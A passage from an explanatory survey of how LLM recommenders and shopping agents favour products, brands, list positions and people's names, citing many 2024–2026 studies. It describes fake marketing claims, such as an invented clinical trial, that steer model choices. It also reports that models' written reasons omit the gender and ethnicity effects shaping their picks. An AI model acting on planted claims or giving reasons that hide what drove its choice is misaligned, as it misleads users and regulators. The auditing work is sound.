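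Always choosing one product over an equal one also reveals little about how strong a model's leaning is. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured that strength in money. They showed GPT-4o two closely matched products, added a sentence to one and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. For six kinds of sentence, the model chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the price increase needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

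### Sentences that work like better ratings

If a small sign of quality can beat a famous name, a seller may only need to fake one. Chu and Hou tested this by keeping the specifications equal and adding a line of marketing to the invented brand. The most effective line cited dermatologists and a peer-reviewed trial with 120 participants, none of which existed. It raised the invented brand's win rate from about 4% to 73.3%, as much as an extra 0.17 stars or a 15.3% discount would.

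Claims of popularity raised the rate to 50.7%. Lines about limited stock, comparisons with expensive products and warnings about skin damage produced rates of only about 10% to 13%. An exaggerated version that cited a Stanford laboratory, a journal article and an award won 92.5% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and every time with Gemini, but it backfired with Claude, winning only 8.8% of the time.

Buecheler and colleagues found a similar split between expert endorsements and claims of scarcity. With GPT-4o, a sentence saying that audio experts recommended a pair of headphones offset a 19.8% price increase, while a warning that few were left offset 1.6%. The same sentence about audio experts offset only 1.9% when the product was a coffee machine, so the model didn't respond to every mention of an expert.

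Chu and Hou then tested competition between sellers, again using lists of ten. When one invented brand used the fake-trial line, the real brand's share fell from 100% to 19.8%. When all nine used it, the real brand's share recovered to 93.8%, as the tiebreaker account would predict. Invented brands without the line received none of 1,414 recommendations while competitors were using it, and the researchers warn that brands must adopt such language or become invisible. But invented brands had received no recommendations before anyone used it either. The experiment therefore shows that the language can win recommendations from the known brand, but not that a rival's marketing leaves an unknown brand worse off.

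### Position, badges, price and rating on one scale

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, fitted the choice model to the behaviour of shopping agents. They built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four and asked each agent to buy one for a typical person. The products came from Amazon listings in eight categories, including staplers, toothpaste and washing machines. In each of 500 trials per category, software randomly shuffled the positions, changed the prices, ratings and review counts, and assigned badges. Because these changes were random, their effects do not reflect hidden differences between the products.

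The researchers estimated how much each feature adds to the sum of quality and bias in the exponent. The table shows their estimates as changes that are easier to compare.

| Change to a product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | +1.22 | +1.05 | +0.34 |
| "Overall Pick" badge | +1.06 | +0.80 | +1.90 |
| "Sponsored" label | −0.14 | −0.25 | −0.26 |
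| Rating 0.1 stars higher | +0.49 | +0.83 | +0.54 |
| Twice as many reviews | +0.29 | +0.51 | +0.35 |
| Price 10% higher | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.21 |

With Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row helped a product about as much as an extra quarter of a star in its rating. Dividing a feature's weight by the weight on the logarithm of price gives the feature's value in money. By this measure, a seller who moved from the bottom row to the top row could charge 113% more with Claude Sonnet 4, 91% more with GPT-4.1 and 17% more with Gemini 2.5 Flash without losing sales. The "Overall Pick" badge was worth a price increase of 92% with Claude Sonnet 4, 65% with GPT-4.1 and 138% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

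Being in the top row is unrelated to the product's quality here, so all the weight the agent gives it is bias. The badge is harder to classify. It was random in the experiment, but on a real site it might reflect sales, returns or reviews that the agent can't see, and a sensible shopper might give it some weight.

These numbers are averages from pages where many things differ at once, and they don't apply to simpler choices. The estimated weight on price implies that if one of eight identical products were 10% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose it about 15% of the time. When Allouah and colleagues ran that test, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the cheaper product every time, and GPT-4.1 did so in 98.8% of trials. As in the skincare experiments, a small difference determined the choice when the options were otherwise the same.

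The choice model is therefore a useful guide to when a leaning can do damage, but its weights are not fixed properties of an LLM. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, a 2026 simulation, shows the risk of treating them as fixed. It gives the best position a bonus of 1.30, while all the differences in quality and price together span about 0.15, so almost nothing but position can affect the choice. In Allouah and colleagues' estimates, by contrast, a 0.3-star higher rating outweighed being in the top row for all three models.

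### Why studies disagree about position

*Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) points out that conventional recommenders typically give the same result whatever the order of the candidates. An LLM reads the candidates in sequence, and their order can affect its answer. In *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Bito, Ren and He (2025) asked Llama 3.3 70B to rank films for a user, then gave it the same films in reverse order. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. The average was 0.67 with ten films and 0.47 with 30. At 0.47, about a quarter of film pairs changed order.

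Some of that disagreement is due to chance, because an LLM can give different answers to the same prompt. When Bito and colleagues repeated ten-film lists without shuffling them, agreement between the answers was 0.90. With shuffling, it was around 0.70, so order made a clear difference beyond chance.

An option often does best when it is listed first, but not always. *Reasoning to Rank* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 ranked the right musical instrument product higher when it came first in the prompt than when it came tenth or twentieth. In the mock shop, GPT-4.1 preferred the left-hand column and Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle ones. If all eight products were identical, Claude's weights imply that a product would be chosen about 27% of the time in its best position and 3.4% in its worst. An update can also reverse a preference. Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly favored the bottom row in its preview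 version but clearly favored the top row in its full release.

Position still mattered when Allouah and colleagues repeated their experiment with a plain text list, so images of the page are not the cause. Labels could also explain the effect, since the first item is usually labelled A or 1. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) tested this by reversing the numbering, and attributes the effect mainly to order. It also reports that choices shifted further towards the start of the list as the number of options grew.

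Other studies found much smaller effects. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), models on average recommended a hotel listed second to fifth 2.1 to 3.7 percentage points less often than one listed first, but for Gemini 2.0 Flash the advantage of first place was about 26 points. In BiasRecBench, moving a weaker option to the start or end of the list changed accuracy by at most 3.5 points.

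*The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) reports that accuracy varied little across five runs with the right answer in random positions. This is weak evidence against position bias, because each run mixed early and late positions. Even a model that strongly favoured the first option would have scored about the same every time.

The quality gap probably explains part of why the studies disagree. Buecheler and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose the first of two products in 56.3% of all trials, and in about 65% of trials where little else separated the products. For models that were highly sensitive to price, being first offset a price increase of no more than 3.2%. It offset an increase of 14.0% for GPT-4o mini and over 80% for two small models that barely responded to price. The contrast with the doubling of price in the mock shop suggests that position matters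 more on a crowded page than between two nearly identical products, although the studies also used different models and formats.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports stronger position bias in people than in AI agents when both chose independently from randomly ordered lists. Shoppers who let an LLM choose for them may therefore reduce the effect of position, depending on the model.

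### Whether close choices make the harm trivial

A leaning displaces the better option most easily when the two are close, so the user arguably ends up with something nearly as good. Some evidence supports this. A tenth of a star was enough to overturn the preference for the known brand in two of Chu and Hou's three models, and a candidate with only one of three qualifications was almost never chosen in BiasRecBench's wide-gap test.

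*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Salvi and colleagues had 2,012 people choose e-books. A chatbot that actively promoted sponsored books led many more people to pick one than conventional search placement did. Afterwards, participants could keep their book or take a dollar, and the researchers found no significant decline in how they valued the books. The experiment tested deliberate persuasion and used one modest measure of satisfaction, so it can't rule out a loss, but it shows that steering a choice doesn't always cause a measurable one.

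The argument is weaker when the gap is an unmet requirement. In the backpack example, the name bonus means that 15 users in every 100 lose the backpack that would have met all their needs, even though the average number of needs met falls only from 2.65 to 2.50. If the unmet need is fitting under the seat, a traveller may have to pay to check the bag. BiasRecBench also counts a missing requirement as a small gap, and in its shopping test a popularity cue caused 18.5 to 28.5 more wrong choices per 100.

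Newer models handle plainly stated requirements well. Allouah and colleagues asked agents for a product within a budget, in a given colour or from a given brand, and only one product on the page qualified. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash never failed, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed only on colour, in 3.8% of trials.

The agents did worse when the user hadn't named the deciding criterion. When one of eight otherwise identical products had a rating 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 missed it in 28.7% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 15.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash always found it. With random ratings between 3.0 and 4.5 stars, the failure rates for Claude and GPT-4.1 fell to 4.7% and 6.0%. Errors were less common when the differences were larger, which limits the harm from any one recommendation.

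A wider gap between the options makes the mistake rarer but more harmful when it happens, so the average harm doesn't simply shrink as the options get closer. With the name bonus in the backpack example, the average user loses 0.15 of a need when the rivals fall one need short, 0.10 when they fall two short and 0.03 when they fall three short. When all the options are equally good, the loss is zero. The average loss is greatest when the gap is a little over one need.

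Small losses also accumulate across users. If a million people asked for that backpack, about 152,000 would miss the best one because of the name bonus. Random errors of the same size would spread those sales across the rivals, but a leaning sends them to one seller. Competition between models may offset some of this, but only if people use a variety of models whose leanings differ. For the same eight fitness watches, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Fitbit Inspire 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it about 25% of the time.

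Suppliers can lose many recommendations even when the options are close and users lose little. The recommendation meets about 6% fewer of the average backpack user's needs than it otherwise would, but the maker of the best backpack and its three ordinary rivals each lose 23% of their recommendations, while the famous brand's more than triple. If all five backpacks were equally good, the four makers without the famous name would each lose 41%. A supplier can also lose all its recommendations. Some staplers in the mock shop, including those from Amazon Basics and Arrow, were never chosen, even though the researchers shuffled the page 1,000 times.

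## Favouring popular items and familiar brands

Popularity bias means recommending well-known items more often than users' needs warrant. LLMs may be prone to it because their training text covers famous films and brands far more thoroughly than obscure ones. However, a film that millions of people enjoyed will suit many users who ask for a recommendation, so recommending it often is not in itself evidence of bias. A fair measure needs some estimate of how much each user wants popular items.

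### Popularity bias in film recommendations

Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, took that estimate from each user's viewing history. By their standard, a recommender should offer blockbusters to people who mostly watch blockbusters, and obscure films to people who mostly watch those. Their measure is

popularity bias = mean of log φ over the recommended films − mean of log φ over the films the user has watched,

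where φ is the number of ratings a film has from all users. Zero means that the recommendations match the user's usual level of popularity, and a positive number means that they are more popular.

The logarithm keeps a few huge hits from determining most of the result. Suppose a user has watched one film with 100 ratings and one with 10,000, and the recommender suggests one with 1,000 and one with 10,000. The ordinary average barely changes, from 5,050 to 5,500, because most of each figure comes from the film with 10,000 ratings. The log measure gives 1.15, which means the typical suggestion is about three times as popular as the typical film the user watched.

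The researchers tested four LLMs on MovieLens 10M, a collection of 10 million film ratings. They gave each LLM a user's viewing history and asked for ten films the user hadn't seen. They compared the LLMs with two collaborative filtering systems, one that looks for films similar to those the user watched and one that looks for users with similar histories. They measured accuracy with a hit rate, which is higher when the ten suggestions include films the user had watched but the researchers had withheld from the history. The third column of the table gives the bias as a ratio.

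| Recommender | Popularity bias | Popularity relative to the user's own films | Top-ten hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most popular films | 1.455 | 4.3 times | 0.014 |
| Similar films | 0.957 | 2.6 times | 0.282 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.682 | 2.0 times | 0.067 |
| Similar users | 0.630 | 1.9 times | 0.411 |
| Claude 1 | 0.565 | 1.8 times | 0.057 |
| GPT-4 | 0.392 | 1.5 times | 0.081 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.377 | 1.5 times | 0.054 |
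| Random films | −4.020 | 0.02 times | 0.001 |

All four LLMs favoured popular films, but three did so less than either collaborative filtering system. The experiment didn't test why, but a likely reason is that collaborative filtering learns from the ratings themselves, and most of those are for popular films. The LLMs were given only one person's history and otherwise relied on what they had learned about films in training. The measure may also miss some of the LLMs' bias, because it counts only MovieLens ratings. A film that critics discuss at length could appear often in an LLM's training text and still have few ratings on MovieLens.

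GPT-4's low popularity bias is less impressive given its lower accuracy, since a recommender can match the popularity of the films a user usually watches and still suggest the wrong ones. The system based on similar users was about five times as accurate, probably because it had everyone's ratings to work with, as Lichtenberg and colleagues point out.

Prompts meant to reduce GPT-4's popularity bias also made its recommendations less accurate. Telling it to match the popularity of the films the user had watched lowered its bias only slightly, from 0.392 to 0.341, and lowered its hit rate from 0.081 to 0.065. Telling it to avoid mainstream blockbusters lowered its bias to −0.972 and its hit rate to 0.005. The true loss of accuracy was probably smaller, because some of the niche films it suggested were missing from the MovieLens catalogue and could not count as hits.

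### The effect of fine-tuning

In their survey of trustworthy recommendation, Wang and colleagues report that LLMs with no extra training for recommendation show weaker popularity bias than conventional systems, but they also cite several studies in which fine-tuning on recommendation data made the bias stronger. Fine-tuning trains an LLM on the same lopsided purchase and viewing records that conventional systems use, and *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* (2025) suggests that the model may absorb popularity patterns from them. A shop's fine-tuned recommender may therefore be more biased towards bestsellers than the general chatbot it was built from.

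*Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining* (2026) gives an example from BIGRec, a fine-tuned LLM recommender. A user chose *The Omen*, which few people in the data had watched, but BIGRec suggested the more popular *Superman III*. A correction for popularity bias changed the suggestion to *'Til There Was You*, another little-watched film, but still not the one the user chose. The example shows that a less popular suggestion isn't necessarily a better one, although a single case can't show how common such errors are.

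Another way to look for the bias is to check which items a model gets wrong. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* divides items into those above and below average popularity, compares the share of unpopular items among right and wrong predictions, and concludes that popularity bias persists in LLMs. This test is less direct than Lichtenberg and colleagues' measure, because a model that does badly on obscure films might be recommending either blockbusters or other obscure films in their place.

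### When the leaning is towards critics' favourites

A work's popularity and prestige often differ. A superhero film may have far more viewers than a classic of Indian cinema, while critics write far more admiringly about the classic. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, tested whether popularity or prestige influences LLMs more.

Researchers chose 200 films. Eighty appear on a list of the 1,000 films most acclaimed by critics but not on a list of the highest-grossing films, 80 appear only on the box-office list, and 40 appear on both. The median critics' film had about 26,000 votes on the film website IMDb, against about 313,000 for the median box-office film. They showed eight models two titles at a time, asked "Which of these two films do you prefer?" and collected 20,000 answers from each model.

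Every model favoured the critics' films over the box-office films. The share of wins ranged from 65.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 87.8% for GPT-5.4. *Spirited Away*, *The Godfather* and *Portrait of a Lady on Fire* ranked among the highest across all the models, and *Cars 2* and *The Angry Birds Movie* among the lowest.

This isn't necessarily a bias against blockbusters, because ordinary viewers also rated the critics' films higher, with a median of 7.8 out of 10 against 7.0 for the box-office films. When Jee and Shaw adjusted for each film's age, number of votes and viewer rating, the models' preference for the critics' films over the box-office films fell from 0.97 to 0.70 standard deviations. Viewer ratings therefore explain only part of the gap. They are also an imperfect guide to what everyone would enjoy, since a slow black-and-white film is rated mostly by people who chose to watch it.

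Among films of the same type, age and rating, the models still tended to prefer the more popular ones, measured by number of votes. But praise in their training text seems to have counted for more than the amount of discussion.

In all four model families, the larger model favoured critics' films more than the smaller one, by 7 to 18 percentage points. This may be because larger models know more about obscure films, and GPT-5.4's results fit that explanation. It chose critics' films over box-office films 17.5 points more often than its smaller version did, but the increase was only 0.7 points for films on both lists, which any model should know. The explanation fits Anthropic's and Alibaba's models less well, because both figures rose by similar amounts.

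The biggest limitation is that the preferences a model states can differ from the recommendations it gives. When Jee and Shaw replaced "prefer" with "like more" or "closer to your taste", the rankings stayed much the same, with correlations of about 0.85. When they asked which film the model would recommend to a general audience, the correlation with the other rankings fell to about 0.3. The models evidently distinguish between a film they rate highly and one that suits most people. A request such as "what's worth seeing?" could mean either, and Jee and Shaw suggest that the leaning towards critics' films may reappear with such ambiguous wording.

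### Which brands a chatbot names

When shoppers ask an open question, such as which running shoes or travel insurance to buy, the model selects the brands it mentions. *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) audited answers to such questions in Italy.

They took phrases that people type into search engines, left out any that named a brand, and turned them into 80 questions about insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty. One was "Which motorbike liability insurance should I choose?" They put each question to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar ten times in each of eight conditions, which produced 19,200 answers. The conditions combined web search on or off with either no information about the buyer or one of three short descriptions. They analysed the 1,176 brands that at least one system had mentioned five or more times, and measured each brand's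 popularity by how often Italians searched for its name on Google.

The systems mentioned and linked to a brand from the most popular fifth 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand in the same sector. Popularity correlated positively with mentions in 23 of 24 combinations of system, sector and search setting. The result for links was less consistent. It was statistically significant in only 8 of 12 combinations, and covered only the 683 brands whose official websites the researchers had identified.

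Those ratios imply that the most popular fifth of brands received roughly 28% to 56% of the mentions. Judging whether this is too much requires comparing it with the brands' share of sales, which the ratios don't include. If these brands make 20% of sales, the systems overrepresent them, but if they make 70%, mentions are spread more evenly than sales. The analysis also left out brands that the systems never or rarely named, so the disadvantage of being obscure is probably greater than the ratios suggest.

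Unlike Lichtenberg and colleagues, the researchers had no record of what each user wanted, and they did not measure product quality. The audit shows a clear preference for popular brands, but it can't show how much of that preference is bias rather than a result of those brands having good products.

### Why web search didn't help small brands

In the audit, web search made almost no difference to the advantage of popular brands, although it ought to help less famous ones by letting a model find brands that it wouldn't name from its training alone. A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.87 more answers out of 100 with web search off, and 0.89 more with it on.

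Part of the explanation for Gemini is that it searched in only 44% of the answers where it could have, while GPT searched in 98% and Perplexity in all of them. But the pattern also held for GPT and Perplexity.

Searching changed which brands appeared but not how much popularity helped. Answers to the same question tended to name similar brands when they came from similar searches. GPT's brands also rarely came from memory alone, since 95.5% of the brand mentions it made with search on appeared in at least one page it had retrieved.

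Models favour popular brands partly because they write their own search terms, and searching for a brand by name returns pages about that brand. In travel, 45% of the popular brands GPT mentioned were already named in its first search, compared with 7% of the least popular. The gap was much smaller in insurance, at 8% against 1%. Popular brands also fill more of the pages that any search returns, which probably adds to the effect.

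Describing the buyer modestly reduced the preference for popular brands. Each of the three descriptions covered the buyer's stage of life, experience with the product and attitude to price in a few sentences. With no description, a tenfold increase in popularity was associated with 0.98 more mentions per 100 answers. This fell to 0.80 for a buyer who wanted to spend as little as possible, and to 0.85 for the same buyer with a different attitude to price. The third description gave 0.89, which was not clearly different from the result with no description. Monaco and colleagues suggest that a description gives the model something to match brands against, so it is less likely to list the best-known ones. When the researchers split the results by system and sector, most of the differences were too small to be significant.

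### The same page under an invented name

Monaco and colleagues ran a name-swap test to find out whether the name itself matters. They gave four models a shopping question and five real product pages, and asked them to rank the pages. The researchers replaced the brand, the product name and any codes or web addresses on one target page, and left every other word unchanged. They repeated this for 24 questions with the pages in different orders, and switched web search off so the models couldn't look anything up.

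The target page ranked 3.21 on average, where 1 is the top, with its real brand and product names, and 3.65 with invented ones. This is familiarity bias, in which a model ranks an item higher because its name appeared in the model's training data, even when the description is the same. The researchers also tested other combinations of names to find the source of the 0.44-place difference.

| Comparison | Advantage in places |
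|---|---|
| Real brand and product over invented brand and product | 0.44 |
| Real product name over invented one, both under the real brand | 0.14 |
| Less-known real brand over invented brand, same invented product | 0.19 |
| Better-known real brand over less-known one, same invented product | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Page rewritten to be clearer or more authoritative, same facts | 0.02 (not significant) |

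The row comparing two real brands shows that putting a famous brand's name on a page helped it no more than a less famous one did, although both did better than an invented name. A model's ranking of pages seems to depend on whether it recognises the brand, and much less on how popular the brand is. Popularity did matter in the audit, where the models had to come up with the brands themselves. A small brand may therefore get a fair ranking once it is on the list but still struggle to get there. However, even the less-known brands in the test were ones that the models had mentioned in the audit, so the test provides little evidence about real businesses that a model has barely encountered.

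The advantage of a real name was smaller here than in Chu and Hou's skincare test, where real brands won every time against invented rivals with equal specifications. Product pages from different companies differ in many ways that a model can use to rank them, so the name affects the ranking less. Removing the real names still lowered the page's rank by almost half a place in a list of five, which could matter when a chatbot shows only the top two or three.

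Companies increasingly pay for generative engine optimization, which means rewriting web pages so that chatbots will recommend them. Monaco and colleagues tried three kinds of rewriting that changed the style and layout but kept all the facts, and none made a noticeable difference. Chu and Hou's line about an invented clinical trial worked much better. This suggests that models respond far more to new claims about a product than to better presentation of the old ones, and that rewriting a page without changing its facts won't make up for an unfamiliar name.

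### Brand-name drugs

A laptop from an unknown company might be worse than one from a famous company, but a brand-name medicine and its generic version contain the same active ingredient, so a strong preference between them is harder to justify.

A group led by Daiju Ueda of Osaka Metropolitan University and Junya Sato of the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas tested this in a study for *Nature Health*. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), which supported the work, announced the results in *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026). According to the announcement, the researchers analysed about 880,000 recommendations from four general models (Llama 4, Gemini 3.1 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and one medical model, MedGemma.

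*When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes the design in more detail. The researchers wrote more than 177,000 fictional patient cases with varied demographic and economic circumstances. Each case named one of 123 combinations of disease and active ingredient, so the model only had to pick a product. US regulators had approved an average of 5.5 products for each ingredient.

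On average, a single product took 97.5% of the first choices. If the models had chosen evenly, each product would have received about 18%. The models also largely agreed with one another, so a patient who asked a second chatbot would usually have heard the same name. The favoured products were mostly brand-name drugs, products prominent in Google searches, and products with their own Wikipedia pages. These features tend to go together, so it is hard to say which of them matters.

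The models' choices often differed from what doctors prescribe. When a simulation replaced the real mix of prescriptions with these choices, pharmacies' yearly cost of buying the drugs rose by $55.6 million, which Wanjek puts at roughly eleven times the original total. That implies an original cost of only about $5 million, so the simulation covers a small part of all drug spending, and the ratio is more informative than the dollar figure.

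The cost of following such advice would probably be lower, because pharmacists can often supply a generic when a doctor prescribes a brand. Some of the models' answers may also reflect ordinary speech, since people often use a famous brand name to mean the drug in general. But a patient who reads that name and buys that brand will pay more.

When the researchers told the models to prioritise cheaper or generic products, the recommendations shifted somewhat in that direction but remained concentrated on a few products. These prompts stated the patient's need, so a model that still chose an expensive brand was doing more than filling in missing information.

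### Global brands, American cities and famous universities

An early study of brand bias, "*Global is Good, Local is Bad?*" (2024) by Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim, found that LLMs associated global brands with positive qualities much more often than they did local brands. The study tested associations, and a model can describe a global coffee chain favourably without recommending it to someone who asks for a good café nearby.

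Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, in *Are They Playing Favourites?*, studied recommendations directly, and not only for consumer brands. Their benchmark, ChoiceEval, has 4,140 questions on 20 topics, including laptops, airlines, universities, governments and places to live. The questions represent nine kinds of user, such as people on a tight budget, people who care about the environment and complete beginners. In March 2025 the researchers put every question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, all since superseded, and recorded the first five recommendations in each answer.

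The models often gave the same answers to very different users. Averaged across topics, a model's most common recommendation appeared in 61% of DeepSeek's answers, 65% of GPT-4o's and 70% of Gemini's. Gemini included Stanford in 84.6% of its answers about universities, and DeepSeek included Samsung in every answer about smartphones. The top recommendations appeared much less often on topics where tastes vary or there are many options. For example, no country appeared in more than 37% of any model's answers about where to live.

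These figures are more informative than a simple count because the users have different needs. The same university shouldn't suit someone who wants an affordable degree and someone who wants a business incubator equally well. But a favourite can be a reasonable answer to many questions. Samsung makes phones at almost every price, and a list of five has room for it alongside more specialised choices. Stanford is harder to defend as an answer to a question like "Which universities have initiatives for stress management?", because many universities do.

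The researchers then compared regions across 11 topics. GPT-4o and Gemini favoured American options over all others combined, with odds ratios of 2.6 and 3.2 (1 means no difference). DeepSeek's ratio was about 1.5, which could have been due to chance. Gemini's preference for American options was strongest for weekend trips. The researchers asked their questions in English from Sweden, and Gemini most often suggested Asheville, North Carolina. GPT-4o most often suggested Portland, and DeepSeek most often suggested Paris.

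ChoiceEval's results don't show that American models favour American companies regardless of merit. GPT-4o's favourite airlines were Emirates and Singapore Airlines, and all three models tended to favour non-American smartphones. Most of the largest social media and dating companies are American, so a neutral model would also name mostly American ones. ChoiceEval doesn't measure quality, so it can't distinguish these cases from favouritism. The comparison between developers is also weak because it covers only two American models and one Chinese model, which differ in many other ways.

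Monaco and colleagues cite a more recent study, *Your LLM Has a Passport* (Betello and colleagues, 2026), which found that open models from the United States, Europe and China each favoured brands from their own region when ranking shopping items. Telling the model where the user lived could change those rankings. This fits the Asheville result, since English-language training text makes the United States a likely default when the model isn't told where the user is.

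### Whether known brands are the safer choice

The best defence of all these leanings is that a well-known brand is usually a safe choice. Many customers have already used its products, it has a reputation to lose, and it will probably still exist if a customer needs to make a warranty claim. Monaco and colleagues acknowledge that established brands often have better quality control and more satisfied customers. The argument is strongest when a mistake would be serious and the user can't check the product, as with an insurer that might refuse to pay or a cheap charger that might overheat.

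The defence also explains why models rank invented brands lower. The brands in Monaco and colleagues' test did not exist and had no websites. A careful human adviser would also hesitate to recommend a company nobody had heard of, even if its product page looked good. Any real name did about as well as a famous one, which fits this explanation, because the models may be treating recognition as a sign that the company is genuine.

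But the same finding weakens the defence of favouring popular brands. If the models used fame as evidence of safety, the better-known brand should have ranked clearly above the less-known one. It didn't, so popular brands may appear more often in open answers because the models produce their names more readily, rather than because of any judgement about risk. The defence also doesn't apply to films, where choosing an obscure title risks little more than a wasted evening.

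A preference for familiar brands is hardest to justify for medicines, because a generic has the same active ingredient as the brand and approval from the same regulator. Doctors avoid switching between products for some drugs, because small differences in dose can matter. This might justify keeping a patient on a product they already take, but not a general preference for brands across 123 combinations of disease and ingredient, especially when the user has asked for something cheaper.

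For most other products, existing studies can't show whether models favour a brand for its fame or its actual record. In a name-swap test, the name may give the model accurate information about the company, and in an audit of real answers, popular brands may have better products. Researchers would need study designs that separate fame from record.

Researchers could test whether a model relies on brand names only when it lacks other evidence about a product. They could add the same independent test results, complaint rates and warranty terms to two product pages, then swap the brand names. If the model was using the name in place of that evidence, the known brand's advantage should largely disappear. If the advantage remained, the safety argument would no longer explain it. Chu and Hou's results give some reason to expect the advantage to shrink, since a slightly better customer rating was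 usually enough to beat a famous skincare brand.

Monaco and colleagues propose comparing a model's recommendations with an independent list of the products on the market, matched for price and specification. Adding laboratory tests or records of returns and complaints would test the defence directly. Among washing machines that cost the same and break down equally often, a model without popularity bias would not name the famous brands more often. The main obstacle is a lack of data, because testing organisations are least likely to have covered small brands.

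They also suggest testing real companies founded after a model's training ended, with web search switched on. Such companies have websites, customers and reviews, so a model that ranks them low can't be reacting to signs that they are fake. However, a cautious adviser might mark them down for their short records. A fairer comparison would be with companies founded shortly before training ended, which are almost as new but may already be in the model's training text.

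## Favouring certain people

When a user asks for a doctor or an employer asks which applicant to interview, the model chooses between people. Unlike a brand name, which can reflect a company's record, a stranger's name gives no information about how well that person treats patients or writes software. A model that treats two equally qualified people differently because of their names therefore has a preference bias. Researchers have found such biases in several settings, but the biases don't all favour the same groups.

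### Choosing between five doctors

Gillani and Baig (2026), in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, ran a conjoint experiment, as Allouah and colleagues did with their mock shop. This design varies all the attributes of the options at random so that researchers can estimate the weight of each one separately. In each trial, Gillani and Baig gave a model cards for five invented family doctors and asked it to recommend one and give a short reason. Software randomly drew each doctor's rating, fee, number of reviews, years in practice and several other details, along with a name that signalled one of two genders and one of five ethnic groups. It also shuffled the order of the cards. The patient was new in town, had a chronic condition or had no insurance. Seven models gave 40,068 usable responses.

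The researchers estimated the effect of a female name by comparing how often the models chose doctors with female names and doctors with male names. The two sets of cards were otherwise alike on average, so any difference comes from the names. When a model chooses among five cards, the average doctor is chosen 20% of the time.

The researchers then converted each effect into a dollar amount. Raising the fee from $90 to $190 lowered a doctor's chance of being recommended by 20 percentage points, or 0.2 points per dollar. A female name raised that chance by 2.5 points, as much as a fee cut of about $12.50 would.

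| Change to a doctor's card | Effect on chance of recommendation (points) | Equivalent fee cut |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.4 | $157 |
| 400 reviews instead of 12 | +8.4 | $42 |
| First on the list instead of lower down (average) | +2.3 | $11 |
| Female name instead of male | +2.5 | $12.50 |
| South Asian name instead of White | +2.9 | $14 |
| Hispanic name instead of White | +2.8 | $14 |
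| Black name instead of White | +1.3 | $7 |
| East Asian name instead of White | +0.3 (not significant) | $1 |

Ratings and fees mattered far more than names. But if half the doctors in a directory are women, a 2.5-point gap gives each woman about 13% more recommendations than a similar man. The effects of gender and ethnicity are also roughly additive, and Hispanic women had a 5.7-point advantage over White men.

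The dollar figures are approximate because the value of a female name depended on the doctor's fee and on the patient. A doctor lost 14.5 points for the first $50 of the fee increase but only 5.6 for the second $50, so a female name was worth about $9 among cheaper doctors and $23 among more expensive ones. The models gave price much more weight when the patient was paying the whole bill, so a female name was worth only $2.40 for the uninsured patient, an amount that could be due to chance, compared with $31 for the newcomer.

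A more serious problem is that the models treated names within the same group differently, so the researchers' planned check that the particular name made no difference failed. They used only four first names and four surnames for each combination of gender and ethnicity. Some of the apparent preference for a group may therefore be a preference for certain names, perhaps ones common in the training text. A different set of names could change or even reverse the smaller effects.

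Six of the seven models were also small, open models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the seventh was GPT-4o-mini, so the results may not apply to the assistants that most patients use. Gillani and Baig ran an exploratory trial of four newer Claude models, including Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, on 50 of the lists. All four chose women more often than men. They also chose East Asian doctors 31% to 36% of the time, compared with 12% to 19% for White doctors and 9% to 13% for Black doctors, a pattern that the main experiment did not show.

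The agreement between the four Claude models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all saw the same 50 lists. If the East Asian names happened to be on cards with better ratings, all four models would appear to favour those names. The researchers also ran this trial inside a coding tool, which adds its own instructions to the prompt.

### Reasons that leave out the name

Gillani and Baig also compared the models' choices with the reasons they gave. Depending on the model, 57% to 91% of the reasons mentioned the doctor's rating and 42% to 56% mentioned the price. Gender and ethnicity were each mentioned in at most 0.03% of the reasons, and position on the list in at most 4%.

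Even a completely candid model would rarely mention gender here, because a 2.5-point effect seldom decides a choice. The chosen doctor usually had a good rating or a low fee that the model could truthfully cite. However, gender accounted for 3.0% of the combined weight of all the attributes, and ethnicity for 3.5%. If the models had mentioned gender in proportion to its weight, they would have mentioned it about a hundred times as often as they did.

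A patient who read the models' reasons would not discover the effect of names, and neither would a regulator who relied on them. To find it, researchers needed thousands of the models' choices between doctors whose other details varied at random. The models weren't necessarily hiding the effect, since an LLM can write a plausible reason without being able to identify what influenced its choice.

### Scholars named from memory

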